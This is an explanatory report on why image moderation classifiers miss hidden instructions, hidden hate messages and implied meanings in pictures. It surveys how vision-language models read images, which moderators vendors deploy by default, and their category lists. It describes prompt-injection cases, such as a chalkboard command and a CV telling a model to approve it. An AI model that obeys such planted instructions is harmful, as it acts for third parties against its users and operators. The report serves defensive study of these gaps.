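# Why image safety classifiers miss instructions hidden in harmless-looking pictures

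## How a picture is screened and how a model reads it

An image safety classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of harm categories, such as sexual content, violence or self-harm. Social networks run such classifiers over what their users post, and companies that sell AI assistants run them over the pictures people upload. Another name for the same program is an image moderator. (It is software, and has nothing to do with the human moderators who review posts by hand.)

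A picture can pass an image moderator and still carry content the operator would want to block. It may contain a hidden instruction, meaning content that an AI model may read as a command although the picture looks harmless to a person, or a word that people notice only when they step back from the screen. The extra content may come from the composition, the arrangement of harmless elements so that together they carry a further meaning. It may also come from a small perturbation, a change to the pixels that a person does not notice but that alters how a model responds. Moderators may miss such pictures for several possible reasons, which call for different fixes. Telling these reasons apart requires some knowledge of what happens to a picture after it is uploaded.

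Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a street to an AI assistant and types "Which city is this?" If the product screens uploads, one copy of the photograph goes to the image moderator. Another copy goes, with the question, to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input and answers in text.

### The route to the moderator

A conventional moderator has two parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a much smaller component, the head, turns the embedding into a verdict. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined five popular classifiers of this type and listed four as based on CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures paired with their captions. One of the four, Q16, compares the embedding of a new picture with two learned reference points, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones.

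Moderators differ internally, but each can be written as a function that takes a picture x and returns k scores, s₁(x), …, sₖ(x), usually between 0 and 1. Each score is for one category, which is a kind of content the moderator is built to score. Each category i has a threshold tᵢ, and the application flags or blocks x if sᵢ(x) > tᵢ for at least one i. Otherwise, it lets x through. The picture therefore affects the decision only through those k scores.

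OpenAI's moderation guide describes a service of this form. Its scores express the model's confidence that a category is present. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film scores more than 0.8 for violence. Some services return words such as "unlikely" and "possible" instead of numbers, and the operator uses one of those words as the threshold for acting. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft service of that kind in *Hate in Plain Sight* and counted "possible" or anything stronger as a flag.

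A flag does not have to block anything. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, which might mean sending a picture to a human reviewer. Developers can also request scores alongside a generated answer. The model then writes its answer as usual, and the developer is responsible for checking the scores before showing the answer to anyone.

Suppose a moderator scores pictures in three categories (sexual content, violence and self-harm), with a threshold of 0.5 for each. The street photograph shows a wet pavement, a parked van and a café with a chalkboard outside. Someone has written an instruction on the chalkboard to answer only in capital letters. The moderator returns 0.01 for sexual content, 0.02 for violence and 0.01 for self-harm, so the photograph passes.

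Those scores are correct, since the photograph contains no nudity, violence or self-harm, but the moderator has no score for written commands. Lowering the thresholds would not help much. If someone wiped the chalkboard clean, the three scores would presumably stay about the same, so a threshold low enough to flag the photograph with the command would also flag the one without it, along with a large share of uploaded street photographs.

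### The route to the model

On the other route, the picture becomes part of what the model reads. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out the common construction. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of embeddings v₁, …, vₘ, which correspond roughly to patches of the picture. A connector, often a small neural network and sometimes just a linear map, projects each of them into the space in which the language model represents words, giving p₁, …, pₘ. The user's typed text goes through its own conversion into e₁, …, eₙ. The program then joins the two lists end to end:

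[p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ]

The language model processes the result as a single sequence, and anything in the picture's part of that sequence can affect how the model handles the typed words.

Inside the model, the picture's entries resemble language quite closely. Krojer and colleagues compared entries from 15 vision-language models with the models' internal representations of words in full sentences, and looked for the closest matches. A patch showing a building, for example, matched the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. Another AI model judged that the matches made sense for 68% of the entries on average. Two older methods had given figures of 32% and 24%. The study looked at descriptions and did not test commands, but its results make it less surprising that words written in a picture can affect a model much as typed words do.

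In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models one harmless instruction at a time, such as to reply with a particular word or to write in French, either typed or as a picture of the text. The models complied almost every time in both cases. The researchers then built 21 pairs of incompatible instructions and presented one of each pair as text and the other as a picture, for 420 queries per model. Every model followed the typed instruction more often. The margin was smallest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which obeyed the typed instruction about twice as often as the pictured one, and largest for Kimi-K2.6, at about 300 to 1.

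Zhang and colleagues attribute this preference for text to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, while pictures enter training as things to describe or answer questions about. Zhang and colleagues report that the preference is largely absent in models that have not yet had instruction training, and that further training on harmless instructions in picture form weakens it. The preference therefore seems to be a by-product of current training, and it offers the least protection when the picture's instruction is compatible with the user's request. For example, a model could answer "Which city is this?" and also obey an order in the picture to use capital letters. The experiment shows that models can act on commands in pictures, but it used only openly printed words, so it doesn't show how well models pick up commands that a person would overlook.

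### Why a picture can give orders

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions in content it was only supposed to process. The term dates from 2022 and first described text attacks. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

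Databases used to have a similar weakness, but David C argues that the fix does not work for language models. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can label input as data and the engine will never execute it. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, including both the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can mark the untrusted part and train the model to treat it as data, but David C expects this to lower the risk without removing it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It reports that when a passage's style conflicts with the label saying who wrote it, the style has more influence on how the model represents the speaker.

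The model can probably distinguish a picture's entries from the rest of its input, since they arrive in a block of their own, but that does not determine whether it should follow instructions that appear in the picture. Someone who photographs a worksheet and types "do exercise 3" wants the model to follow printed instructions, while someone who photographs a street does not. Both pictures go through the same encoder and connector, and neither has a reliable mark separating material to describe from instructions to obey.

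Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, pictures have no authority by default. The model must treat any instruction in a picture as information unless typed text from the user or developer delegates authority to the picture. This sensible rule covers both the worksheet and the street, but training a model to follow it doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI writes in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and that it can be extremely difficult for a model to tell injected instructions from the developer's own when untrusted text arrives without clear formatting.

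*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) offers some evidence on how far such training reaches. The researchers trained models to put higher-ranking instructions ahead of lower-ranking ones, using only text conflicts. The training carried over partly to instructions in pictures, but failed when the model had to decode an instruction or piece it together from picture and text. They also point out that the stakes rise when a model works from screenshots and takes actions. An assistant that names the city in capital letters does no harm, but one that can send email or spend money could.

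### Instructions, messages and implied meanings

The research on what moderators miss covers three kinds of picture, and it is easy to run them together.

The chalkboard in the photograph has an instruction for a model written on it. Any harm would come from what the model does next, and a person looking at the photograph might not look closely at the board.

A hidden message, by contrast, is a word or symbol concealed in a picture and meant for human viewers. *Hate in Plain Sight*, by Qu and colleagues, describes a well-known AI-generated street scene in which the crowd's clothing forms the word "OBEY" when seen from a distance. Although the word is a command, it is addressed to people. The paper's own test set consists of 1,571 pictures that conceal slurs or hate symbols in ordinary scenes. Annotators spotted the message immediately in 1,031 of them and needed a blurred or shrunken copy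 for the other 540.

The remaining kind is a set of harmless pictures that imply something harmful when viewed together, though none contains an instruction or a concealed symbol. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) study such sets in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. One of their examples shows scattered pills, then an empty medicine bottle, then a man lying down. Each picture would pass screening on its own, but the sequence suggests a suicide by overdose.

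The best public tests of moderators in commercial use deal with hidden hate messages and implied meanings. Their pictures are not addressed to a model, so the results bear on hidden instructions only by analogy, and a moderator that misses one kind of picture may catch the other. For example, a program that extracts visible words could easily read a legible chalkboard but might find no text in a slur made of rooftops and shadows. A picture that gets past a moderator also may not work on a model. The nine vision-language models that Qu and colleagues tested could seldom name even a single digit hidden in a scene, and a model that cannot read a message is unlikely to follow it.

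### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a moderator does on a test. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lv and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderator on 287 unsafe sets of pictures and 287 safe ones, joining each set into one composite picture because the service judges pictures singly. Their percentages work out to these counts:

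| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sets | 47 | 240 | 287 |
| Safe sets | 10 | 277 | 287 |

Recall is 47 out of 287, or about 16%, and the false-alarm rate is 10 out of 287, or about 3.5%. Overall accuracy is 56%, only about six points higher than the 50% a moderator would get on the same test by passing everything.

Lowering the threshold can only add to the pictures that the application flags, so recall and the false-alarm rate either rise or stay the same. An operator who wants to miss fewer harmful pictures generally has to accept more false alarms. Because most uploads are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can lead to many wrong flags. At 3.5%, a million harmless pictures would produce about 35,000.

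Moderators also differ in how they trade recall against false alarms. On hateful pictures in *UnsafeBench*, Q16 had a recall of about 69% and a false-alarm rate of about 17%, while GPT-4V, an early vision-language model that the researchers used as a classifier, had a recall of about 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 43%. Both systems are old now, but the comparison shows why recall alone isn't enough to choose between moderators. The main test in *Hate in Plain Sight* contains only hateful pictures, so the "accuracy" it reports is recall, and a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from it.

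### Four candidate explanations

More than one of these may hold for the same picture:

- The explanation from labels is that moderators have no category for instructions, so their developers never trained them to look for any.
- The explanation from perception is that the vision encoder registers the scene in a picture and largely loses the pattern that parts of the scene form.
- The explanation from combination is that the harm arises only when someone puts several harmless elements together, which a moderator that judges them separately does not do.
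- The explanation from inputs is that the moderator and the model do not read the same thing, because the two routes may resize, crop or encode the picture differently, and content that has an effect on one route may have none on the other.

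## Which image moderators are in use, and how that is known

How much each of the four explanations matters in practice depends on which moderators screen the pictures people upload to AI models. Companies disclose little about this. Most of the public information comes from manuals for commercial services, which can show that developers are able to screen pictures with a service, but not that any of them do.

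The strongest evidence that an image moderator is in use is a company's own account of what its product runs, provided the company makes clear that the moderator checks pictures as well as text. A named customer is nearly as strong, on the same condition. Documentation for a commercial service is weaker, though it counts for more when the service is on by default, because many customers presumably leave it on. A researcher's remark that a service is common is only as strong as the evidence behind it. Download counts for open models, which anyone can copy and run, are the weakest evidence. They measure use poorly, because a company can check millions of pictures with a model it downloaded once, and thousands of downloads can come from an automated test rather than a deployed product.

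### Azure's filter blocks by default

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business, which rents computing power and AI models, including OpenAI's, to other companies. Its moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, scores text and pictures for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service went on general sale in October 2023, as BetaNews reported in *Microsoft launches Azure AI Content Safety to filter harmful content* (2023).

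According to Microsoft, Content Safety powers the filter inside Azure OpenAI, the part of Azure that supplies OpenAI's models. The filter is on unless a customer changes it, and for chat models that accept pictures, Microsoft says the default settings cover both the user's input and the model's reply. The filter grades content in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and acts on anything rated medium or above. By Microsoft's definitions, a photograph of a gun on display would rate low for violence and pass. A photograph of a gun being used against a target would rate medium, so Azure would refuse the request and return an error that names the category.

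According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the default filter covers OpenAI's models and every other model that Azure sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper. Azure also has a catalogue of models that customers can use without running the hardware themselves. Microsoft applies Content Safety filters to these too, filtering content rated medium severity or higher for text models and low severity or higher for image models. Customers can adjust the thresholds, and the documentation doesn't state how many do. Even so, this is probably the best public evidence of an image moderator being used with commercial models on a large scale, because the filters are on by default.

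Microsoft discloses less about what is inside its filters. It calls them "neural multiclass classification models", meaning neural networks that sort an input into one of several classes, in this case the severity levels. *Azure AI Content Safety* (2024) mentions that a sister product, Azure AI Vision, combines Florence, one of Microsoft's general-purpose vision models, with Content Safety to find harmful pictures. That does not establish that Florence is the encoder in the default filter. This matters for the explanation from perception, because outsiders who don't know the encoder can test the service only through its inputs and outputs.

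Microsoft has also said that it relies on Content Safety in its own products. In *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, which dates from the 2023 launch, Sarah Bird, then a responsible-AI lead at Microsoft, described the technology as essential to releasing chat features responsibly in Bing, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure Machine Learning. A Microsoft brochure gives a similar list. A company's account of its own products would rank at the top of the scale, but Bird was talking about chat features in general. Nothing in the account shows that pictures went through the service in any of the four products, and the statement is now three years old.

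There is slightly more evidence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft states that Copilot uses Azure OpenAI for processing, where the filter is on by default, and lists "image protections" among the safeguards it always enforces. These statements suggest that uploaded pictures pass through Content Safety, but they do not confirm it, because "image protections" could also mean limits on the pictures Copilot makes or a refusal to identify people in photographs.

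It is harder to tell which image moderator, if any, the consumer version of Copilot uses. In the *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)*, Microsoft (2026) says it runs every prompt through several input classifiers, together with the conversation so far and the system message (Microsoft's standing instructions to the model). Microsoft defines a prompt as text, pictures or audio, which suggests that the classifiers process pictures. But it later describes them as classifying text, and the only check it describes specifically for uploaded pictures is a search for child sexual abuse imagery. The note, from August 2026, never mentions Azure AI Content Safety. Consumer Copilot may well use a general image moderator, but Microsoft does not say so in the note.

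Microsoft named two customers at the launch. South Australia's education department used Content Safety to block inappropriate questions and filter answers in a trial of EdChat, a chatbot for schools, with nearly 1,500 students and 150 teachers. Shell used the service to check every input and output on an internal AI platform that could generate both pictures and text. Neither account mentions pictures that people upload. In a later catalogue entry, also titled *Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft lists reviewing images uploaded to social networks as a use for the service, but doesn't name any networks that use it.

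### Services that a developer has to switch on

OpenAI's omni-moderation is free to any developer and runs only when a developer's program calls it. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, a general model that handles both text and pictures, as it explained in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It is therefore much larger and more flexible than a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top, and it can judge a picture alone or together with the accompanying text.

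The announcement named two customers. Grammarly used the service as one of the safeguards on its writing assistant's output, and ElevenLabs used it alongside its own tools to scan content from its audio products. The vendors describe none of the four named customers, including Microsoft's two, as screening uploaded pictures.

OpenAI's information sheet from June 2026, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), still describes the version of the moderator released in September 2024. The code examples in OpenAI's developer guide now pair the moderator with GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless OpenAI has replaced the underlying model since June, developers who copy those examples are using a 2024 model to do the screening for a model from late 2026. The sheet gives a performance score for each of 13 categories, all measured on text. It gives no score for pictures, so outside tests, such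 as the one by Lv and colleagues, carry more weight.

A program can send the picture to the moderator first and pass it on to the model only if the scores are acceptable. Inline scores arrive with the model's answer, which is too late for this kind of screening. A user complained about this in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff confirmed in a reply that inline scores do not stop the model from processing an input, and recommended the separate check to anyone who wants to screen inputs first.

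The inline method has another drawback for products that display an answer as the model generates it, because OpenAI delivers the scores only when the full answer is ready. By then the user may have read most of it. The method is especially poorly suited to hidden instructions. Even if a moderator could detect one, the model would have processed the picture before the application received a score. The application could still withhold the answer or block an action the model had requested, but only if its developer had written it to wait for the scores.

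Amazon's equivalent is part of Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models. A Bedrock customer can set up a guardrail, a bundle of filters that checks what users send and what the model returns. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, a new guardrail has its text option on and its image option off. A developer who wants to screen images has to create a guardrail, turn on the image option and choose a filter strength for each category. If the image option stays off, the guardrail checks only text, even if the model also accepts images.

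The image filters in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails became generally available in March 2025, and customers can also use them with models outside Bedrock. AWS advertised in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) that the safeguards block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content, but it did not describe the test behind that figure or name a customer.

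Google's Model Armor screens the prompts and responses of AI applications, including applications that run on other companies' clouds. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes two modes. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor logs violations and lets the request continue. In "inspect and block" mode, it returns a verdict, and the service that called it must do the blocking. Google recommends that customers start in "inspect only" mode, to learn how often the filters would flag a violation, and switch to blocking later. A company could therefore truthfully say that it screens every picture with Model Armor even if every picture still reaches the model. If the company hasn't turned on Google's logging service, it won't have a record of the violations.

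Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* first list picture screening on 25 June 2026, as a preview, Google's label for features that are not yet on general release. A setting for it appeared in the Google Cloud console on 1 July. Google says it made Model Armor a default part of Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for companies, in September 2025, nine months before Model Armor could screen pictures. The release notes do not show whether Gemini Enterprise has since turned the feature on.

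The same setting name can mean different things on these services. On Bedrock, "high" is the strictest strength and blocks the most. On Model Armor, "high" is a confidence threshold, so the filter flags only content that it rates as nearly certain to be a violation. Google suggests this setting as the starting point for hate speech and harassment. On Azure, the default threshold is "medium", and raising it to "high" would let more through.

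Amazon and Google also sell older stand-alone moderators. Amazon's Rekognition returns labels for unsafe content with a confidence score for each, and Google's SafeSearch, part of its Cloud Vision service, rates how likely a picture is to fall into each of a few categories. Both check a picture only when a program sends it to them, and that program determines what happens with the result. The fact that they are on sale shows only that they are available.

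### What OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own uploads

OpenAI has said several times that it screens the pictures people upload to ChatGPT. Most of the detail concerns child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI detects using a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and hash matching, which compares a numerical fingerprint of each upload with those of known illegal pictures. In a letter to US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI wrote that it applies another fingerprint filter, from the Take It Down programme, to all image uploads across its products, except those from customers who meet strict conditions for an exemption.

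These statements are specific, concern the company's own products, and describe checks that run without anyone asking for them. That makes them about the strongest public evidence on the scale above. But the checks are narrow by design. Hash matching finds pictures that are already on a list, so it would miss a new photograph of a street with a command on a chalkboard.

OpenAI has been less specific about its wider screening. In October 2025 it wrote that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, but it did not name the model that handles images in general. That model might be omni-moderation, a relative of it or something else. Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, also ran its input prompts and output frames through what OpenAI called multi-modal moderation classifiers, but Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*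 (2025).

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives the fullest description of a screen on uploaded pictures, in this case for the tool that makes and edits pictures. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a "safety reasoning model" examines all the text and pictures going into the generator, and later the finished picture. It blocks the request if it finds a violation. OpenAI describes it as a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies and the intent of a prompt. This is closer to a guard model (a language or vision-language model trained to judge content against a written policy) than to a moderator that returns a score for each category.

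OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. With the main version of the generator, the system would have shown an unsafe picture for about 1.1% of the prompts. This figure does not measure how well the reasoning model spots something hidden in an innocent-looking upload.

ChatGPT may check a photograph differently when a user asks to edit it than when a user asks a question about it. OpenAI describes the check on edits step by step, but describes the check on questions only in general terms. Public tests of omni-moderation may not apply to either check.

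The picture tests in chat models' system cards can mislead readers looking for evidence of image moderators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which forbidden requests combine text and pictures. OpenAI ran its safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards and measured whether the model's answers were safe. A good result therefore shows that the model itself handles such requests well, but not whether a moderator would have blocked the picture before it reached the model. OpenAI adds that it has further safeguards in production, such as classifiers, but it mentions them while discussing attempts to talk the model out of its refusals.

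According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic also runs classifiers that check what users send to Claude Fable 5, a public model, for requests involving biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, the development of advanced AI, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). A classifier could look for these subjects in typed text, pictures or both, so the list doesn't show whether Anthropic screens pictures or which tools it would use to do so.

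### Chinese services and open models

The only evidence that the moderators sold by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent are in use is one sentence by outside researchers. Lv and colleagues tested these three services and OpenAI's, and described all four as commonly used in real-world applications, but gave no usage figures and named no customers. The claim is plausible because all three companies run large online platforms as well as selling cloud services, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, probably uses its own moderator. Nothing else supports the claim, and it leaves open which applications use the services and whether those applications block anything.

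Open guard models are easier to examine because anyone can download and test them. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and checks both text and pictures. ShieldGemma 2, from Google, checks pictures. Neither is a fixed part of any product, and a developer can use one to check a model's inputs, check its outputs, or not use one at all. Lv and colleagues included Llama Guard 4 in their comparison, which shows that researchers use it but not whether commercial products do.

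The safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, can more fairly be said to run by default, because early versions of the generator included it. It compares CLIP's embedding of each finished picture with the embeddings of a fixed set of unwanted concepts, and withholds the picture if the match is too close. It has limited relevance here because it screens pictures that a model has made, while hidden instructions arrive in pictures that a model is about to read. People who run the generator on their own computers can also remove it.

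### Availability is not use

The availability of a moderation service does not show how many products enable it or how many screen images some other way. In the forum thread about inline scores, one developer described a working product that detects abusive uploads by asking a general vision model questions, without a dedicated moderator. A survey of moderation services would miss that product.

This limits how much we can learn about the products people use by testing any one moderator. Lv and colleagues found that omni-moderation caught about 16% of harmful picture sets. That result applies to applications whose developers chose to call omni-moderation, but it is little evidence about ChatGPT. A comparable weakness in Azure's filter would affect every customer who had accepted the default.

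| Service or product | Evidence of deployment | Default behaviour | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, in Azure OpenAI | Microsoft states that it powers the built-in filter | On; blocks from medium severity | Undated, current documentation |
| Azure AI Content Safety, in Microsoft's own products | Microsoft names four products, without mentioning pictures | Not stated for pictures | October 2023 |
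| Consumer Copilot | Microsoft describes input classifiers and a scan of uploads for child abuse imagery | On; general screening of pictures unclear | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT uploads | OpenAI says that it classifies images, and names tools only for child abuse material | On | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | OpenAI describes a safety reasoning model | On; blocks inputs and outputs | Undated, about September 2026 |
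| OpenAI omni-moderation | Free to developers; two named customers, neither for pictures | Off until called; returns scores and does not block | September 2024 and June 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, image filters | On sale to developers | Off until a customer enables the image option | March 2025 |
| Google Model Armor, image screening | Available to developers in preview | The customer chooses between logging and blocking | June 2026 |
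| Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent moderators | Lv and colleagues call them commonly used | Not stated | July 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open model; Lv and colleagues tested it | Runs only where someone installs it | July 2026 |

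## The explanation from labels: the classifiers were never asked

According to the explanation from labels, hidden instructions get through mainly because a classifier can report only content that fits its categories. Nearly all the categories that vendors apply to pictures cover things shown in them, such as blood or a naked body, and almost none cover instructions to the reader. If that is right, a classifier that passes the photograph of the chalkboard is working as its developers intended. Readers can check much of this explanation against the category lists that the main vendors publish.

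### What the lists name

OpenAI's moderation guide lists 13 categories, and six of them apply to pictures: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three kinds of self-harm content. The other seven apply only to text. They include hate, harassment and "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on illicit acts. OpenAI gives the example "how to shoplift". If a developer sends only a photograph of a poster with that phrase on it, the illicit score will be 0.

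A 0 on a picture for a text-only category is easy to misread, because it means the service did not assess the picture for that category, whereas a score near 0 for violence means the model found little sign of violence. Developers can tell the two apart by checking the response field that shows which kinds of input each score applies to.

When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it wrote that it was working to extend more categories to pictures. According to its June 2026 information sheet, OpenAI still scores pictures in the same six categories.

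One of the six categories, "self-harm/instructions", comes closer to covering commands. It applies to content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it, in pictures as well as text. But such content is meant for a human reader and is harmful because of its subject. An instruction telling an assistant to forward someone's emails has nothing to do with self-harm, so it would fall outside the category.

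Azure uses the same four categories for text and pictures, but Microsoft defines them differently for each. On the text scale, which runs from 0 to 7, direct instructions for harming specific people rate 5 for violence, and explicit instructions for suicide rate 6 for self-harm. On the picture scale, the top rating in both categories is for explicit depictions with "high gore". Most of Microsoft's examples for pictures begin with "depictions of" or "representations of", though the hate category also includes imagery that promotes avoiding a group of people. Microsoft has a separate model for pictures combined with text, and its definition of severe self-harm content mentions instructions, but like those on the text scale, they are instructions to people.

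The same guide lists a feature called Task Adherence, which checks whether an AI agent's actions match what the user asked for. It might catch an agent that had obeyed a command in a picture, but it examines the agent's behaviour, not the picture.

Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories for Google's older service: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. Google Cloud defines adult content by what may appear in the picture, such as nudity or sexual activity.

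Rekognition has ten top-level categories, according to AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*. The labels beneath them are as specific as "Middle Finger", "Air Crash", "Pills" and "Kissing on the Lips". When AWS moved customers from an earlier list to this one in 2024, it split "Suggestive" into two categories, one for swimwear and underwear and one for kissing and milder nudity, and divided explicit nudity by body part. The new list is more detailed, but its labels still describe only things a camera could record.

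| Service | What it scores in a picture sent without text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Sexual content; violence; graphic violence; self-harm; self-harm intent; self-harm instructions |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate and fairness; sexual content; violence; self-harm |
| Google SafeSearch | Adult; spoof; medical; violence; racy |
| Amazon Rekognition | Explicit; non-explicit nudity of intimate parts and kissing; swimwear or underwear; violence; visually disturbing; drugs and tobacco; alcohol; rude gestures; gambling; hate symbols |
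| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate; insults; sexual content; violence; in some regions also misconduct and prompt attack |

The clearest exception is in the last row, since AWS defines a prompt attack partly as an attempt to override a developer's instructions.

### From labels to a trained moderator

The list of categories has its effect long before anyone uses the moderator, because it determines how annotators label the training pictures.

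In Qu and colleagues' *UnsafeBench*, annotators read definitions of 11 categories and marked each picture as safe, unsafe or "not applicable". Two annotators worked independently, and a third labelled the pictures they disagreed on. "Not applicable" was for pictures the annotators could not judge, including blurry ones and ones with unidentifiable text. The researchers left these 2,786 pictures, more than a fifth of the original 12,932, out of the final dataset.

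Under those rules, the street photograph with a legible command would presumably have been labeled safe. If the writing had been too faint to read, the photograph might have been dropped. Either way, a moderator trained on the labels would have had no examples of a harmless scene made unsafe by a command in it.

Training then adjusts the moderator so that its scores match the labels more closely. A standard measure of the mismatch, or loss, is binary cross-entropy. Let yᵢ be 1 if annotators placed the picture in category i and 0 if they did not. The loss for a picture x is then

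L(x) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log sᵢ(x) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ(x))]

For the street photograph, every yᵢ is 0, with or without the command on the chalkboard. Only the second part of each term remains, and the loss is lowest when every score is 0. Suppose the writing raised the self-harm score from 0.01 to 0.6. That category's loss would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.92, and further training would push the score back down. Under these labels the photograph is a correct negative, so training on more pictures labelled the same way would only make the moderator pass it more consistently.

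Commercial vendors may use a different loss, but any loss that rewards agreement with the labels should have this effect. The choice of examples to label also matters. OpenAI built its training set from de-identified real-world data, expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning, in which the model's outputs help select what people label next. Active learning usually selects examples the model is unsure about. This improves the model on borderline cases in existing categories, but a photograph that scores 0.01 in every category is unlikely to be selected.

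New labels can greatly improve a classifier. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data for an earlier, text-only version of its moderator raised its average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall.

Yeh, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *T2Vs Meet VLMs*, made a similar criticism of existing training sets. They argued that many were built around harmful objects, such as guns, knives and cigarettes, so detectors trained on them learn to look for the objects and ignore the context. To test this, they assembled 10,000 pictures, half of them harmful, in ten categories that included misinformation and privacy violations. They searched for some harmless pictures that an object detector might flag, such as a cook holding a knife.

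NudeNet, a nudity detector, caught 2.7% of the harmful pictures. Q16, which flags morally negative pictures, caught 11.4%. HOD, which detects harmful objects, caught 44% but also flagged 25% of the harmless pictures. Hive, a commercial moderation tool, did best of the four, catching 52% of the harmful pictures and flagging 17% of the harmless ones.

NudeNet wasn't trained to find misinformation, so its result is hardly a failure. Q16's result is more surprising, because it had caught about 69% of the hateful pictures in *UnsafeBench*. Part of the gap may come from the labels in the newer test, which Yeh and colleagues produced by having three copies of GPT-4V debate each picture. The same procedure matched human ratings on 82.5% of the pictures in another dataset, so some of the apparent misses are probably pictures that people would have called harmless.

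### Good at what they were built for

If missing categories are the problem, moderators should do much better on content their categories do cover, and they do.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkers on 400 generated pictures to find a way to spot unsafe output from image generators. Two people labelled each picture as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with the final labels on 89.2% of the pictures, the checker from an earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, on 73.5%, and the checker that came with Stable Diffusion on 59.0%. Agreement also counts safe pictures that were correctly passed, so these figures don't give recall or show how many of the errors were missed unsafe pictures and how many were false alarms.

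The low figure for Stable Diffusion's checker roughly fits the explanation from labels. Leng and colleagues counted sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as unsafe. Stable Diffusion's checker looks for 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "porn", and Qu and colleagues treated it as covering sexual content only. It came second among the seven classifiers they tested on that content, but across all five kinds it did little better than chance.

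Coverage can't explain the whole ranking, though. The *Unsafe Diffusion* checker covers all five kinds of content, yet it did worse than OpenAI's, which has no picture category for hate or politics. OpenAI's model is much larger, which may have helped, and the 400 pictures may have included few hateful or political ones.

Leng and colleagues also found that some generators, given complicated prompts, produced garbled images or pictures that displayed words from the prompt instead of a scene. When they tried 50 prompts from 4chan, a message board known for abusive posts, OpenAI's moderator passed 99.4% of the failed pictures that resulted. They regard these pictures as harmless, which seems reasonable. The result is consistent with a moderator that responds to naked bodies and blood but not to obscene lettering, though the evidence is weak because much of the lettering was illegible.

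The commercial services catch most pornography. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 unaltered pictures from the pornography dataset LSPD, SafeSearch flagged 98.5%, Rekognition 96.2% and OpenAI's moderator 91.2%. These figures measure recall only if every picture in the sample was pornographic, and they come without a false-alarm rate. Even so, OpenAI's 91% is far above the 16% that Lv and colleagues measured for its moderator on harmful meanings implied across several pictures.

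The 88% that AWS advertises for Bedrock sounds similar, but as a vendor's claim about a best case it adds little.

### What UnsafeBench could and couldn't measure

*UnsafeBench* tested classifiers category by category in 2024. Those classifiers are old now, but researchers still use the benchmark's pictures. *KidsNanny* (2026), for example, describes a moderation system for child safety and tests it on the 1,054 pictures in the sexual category.

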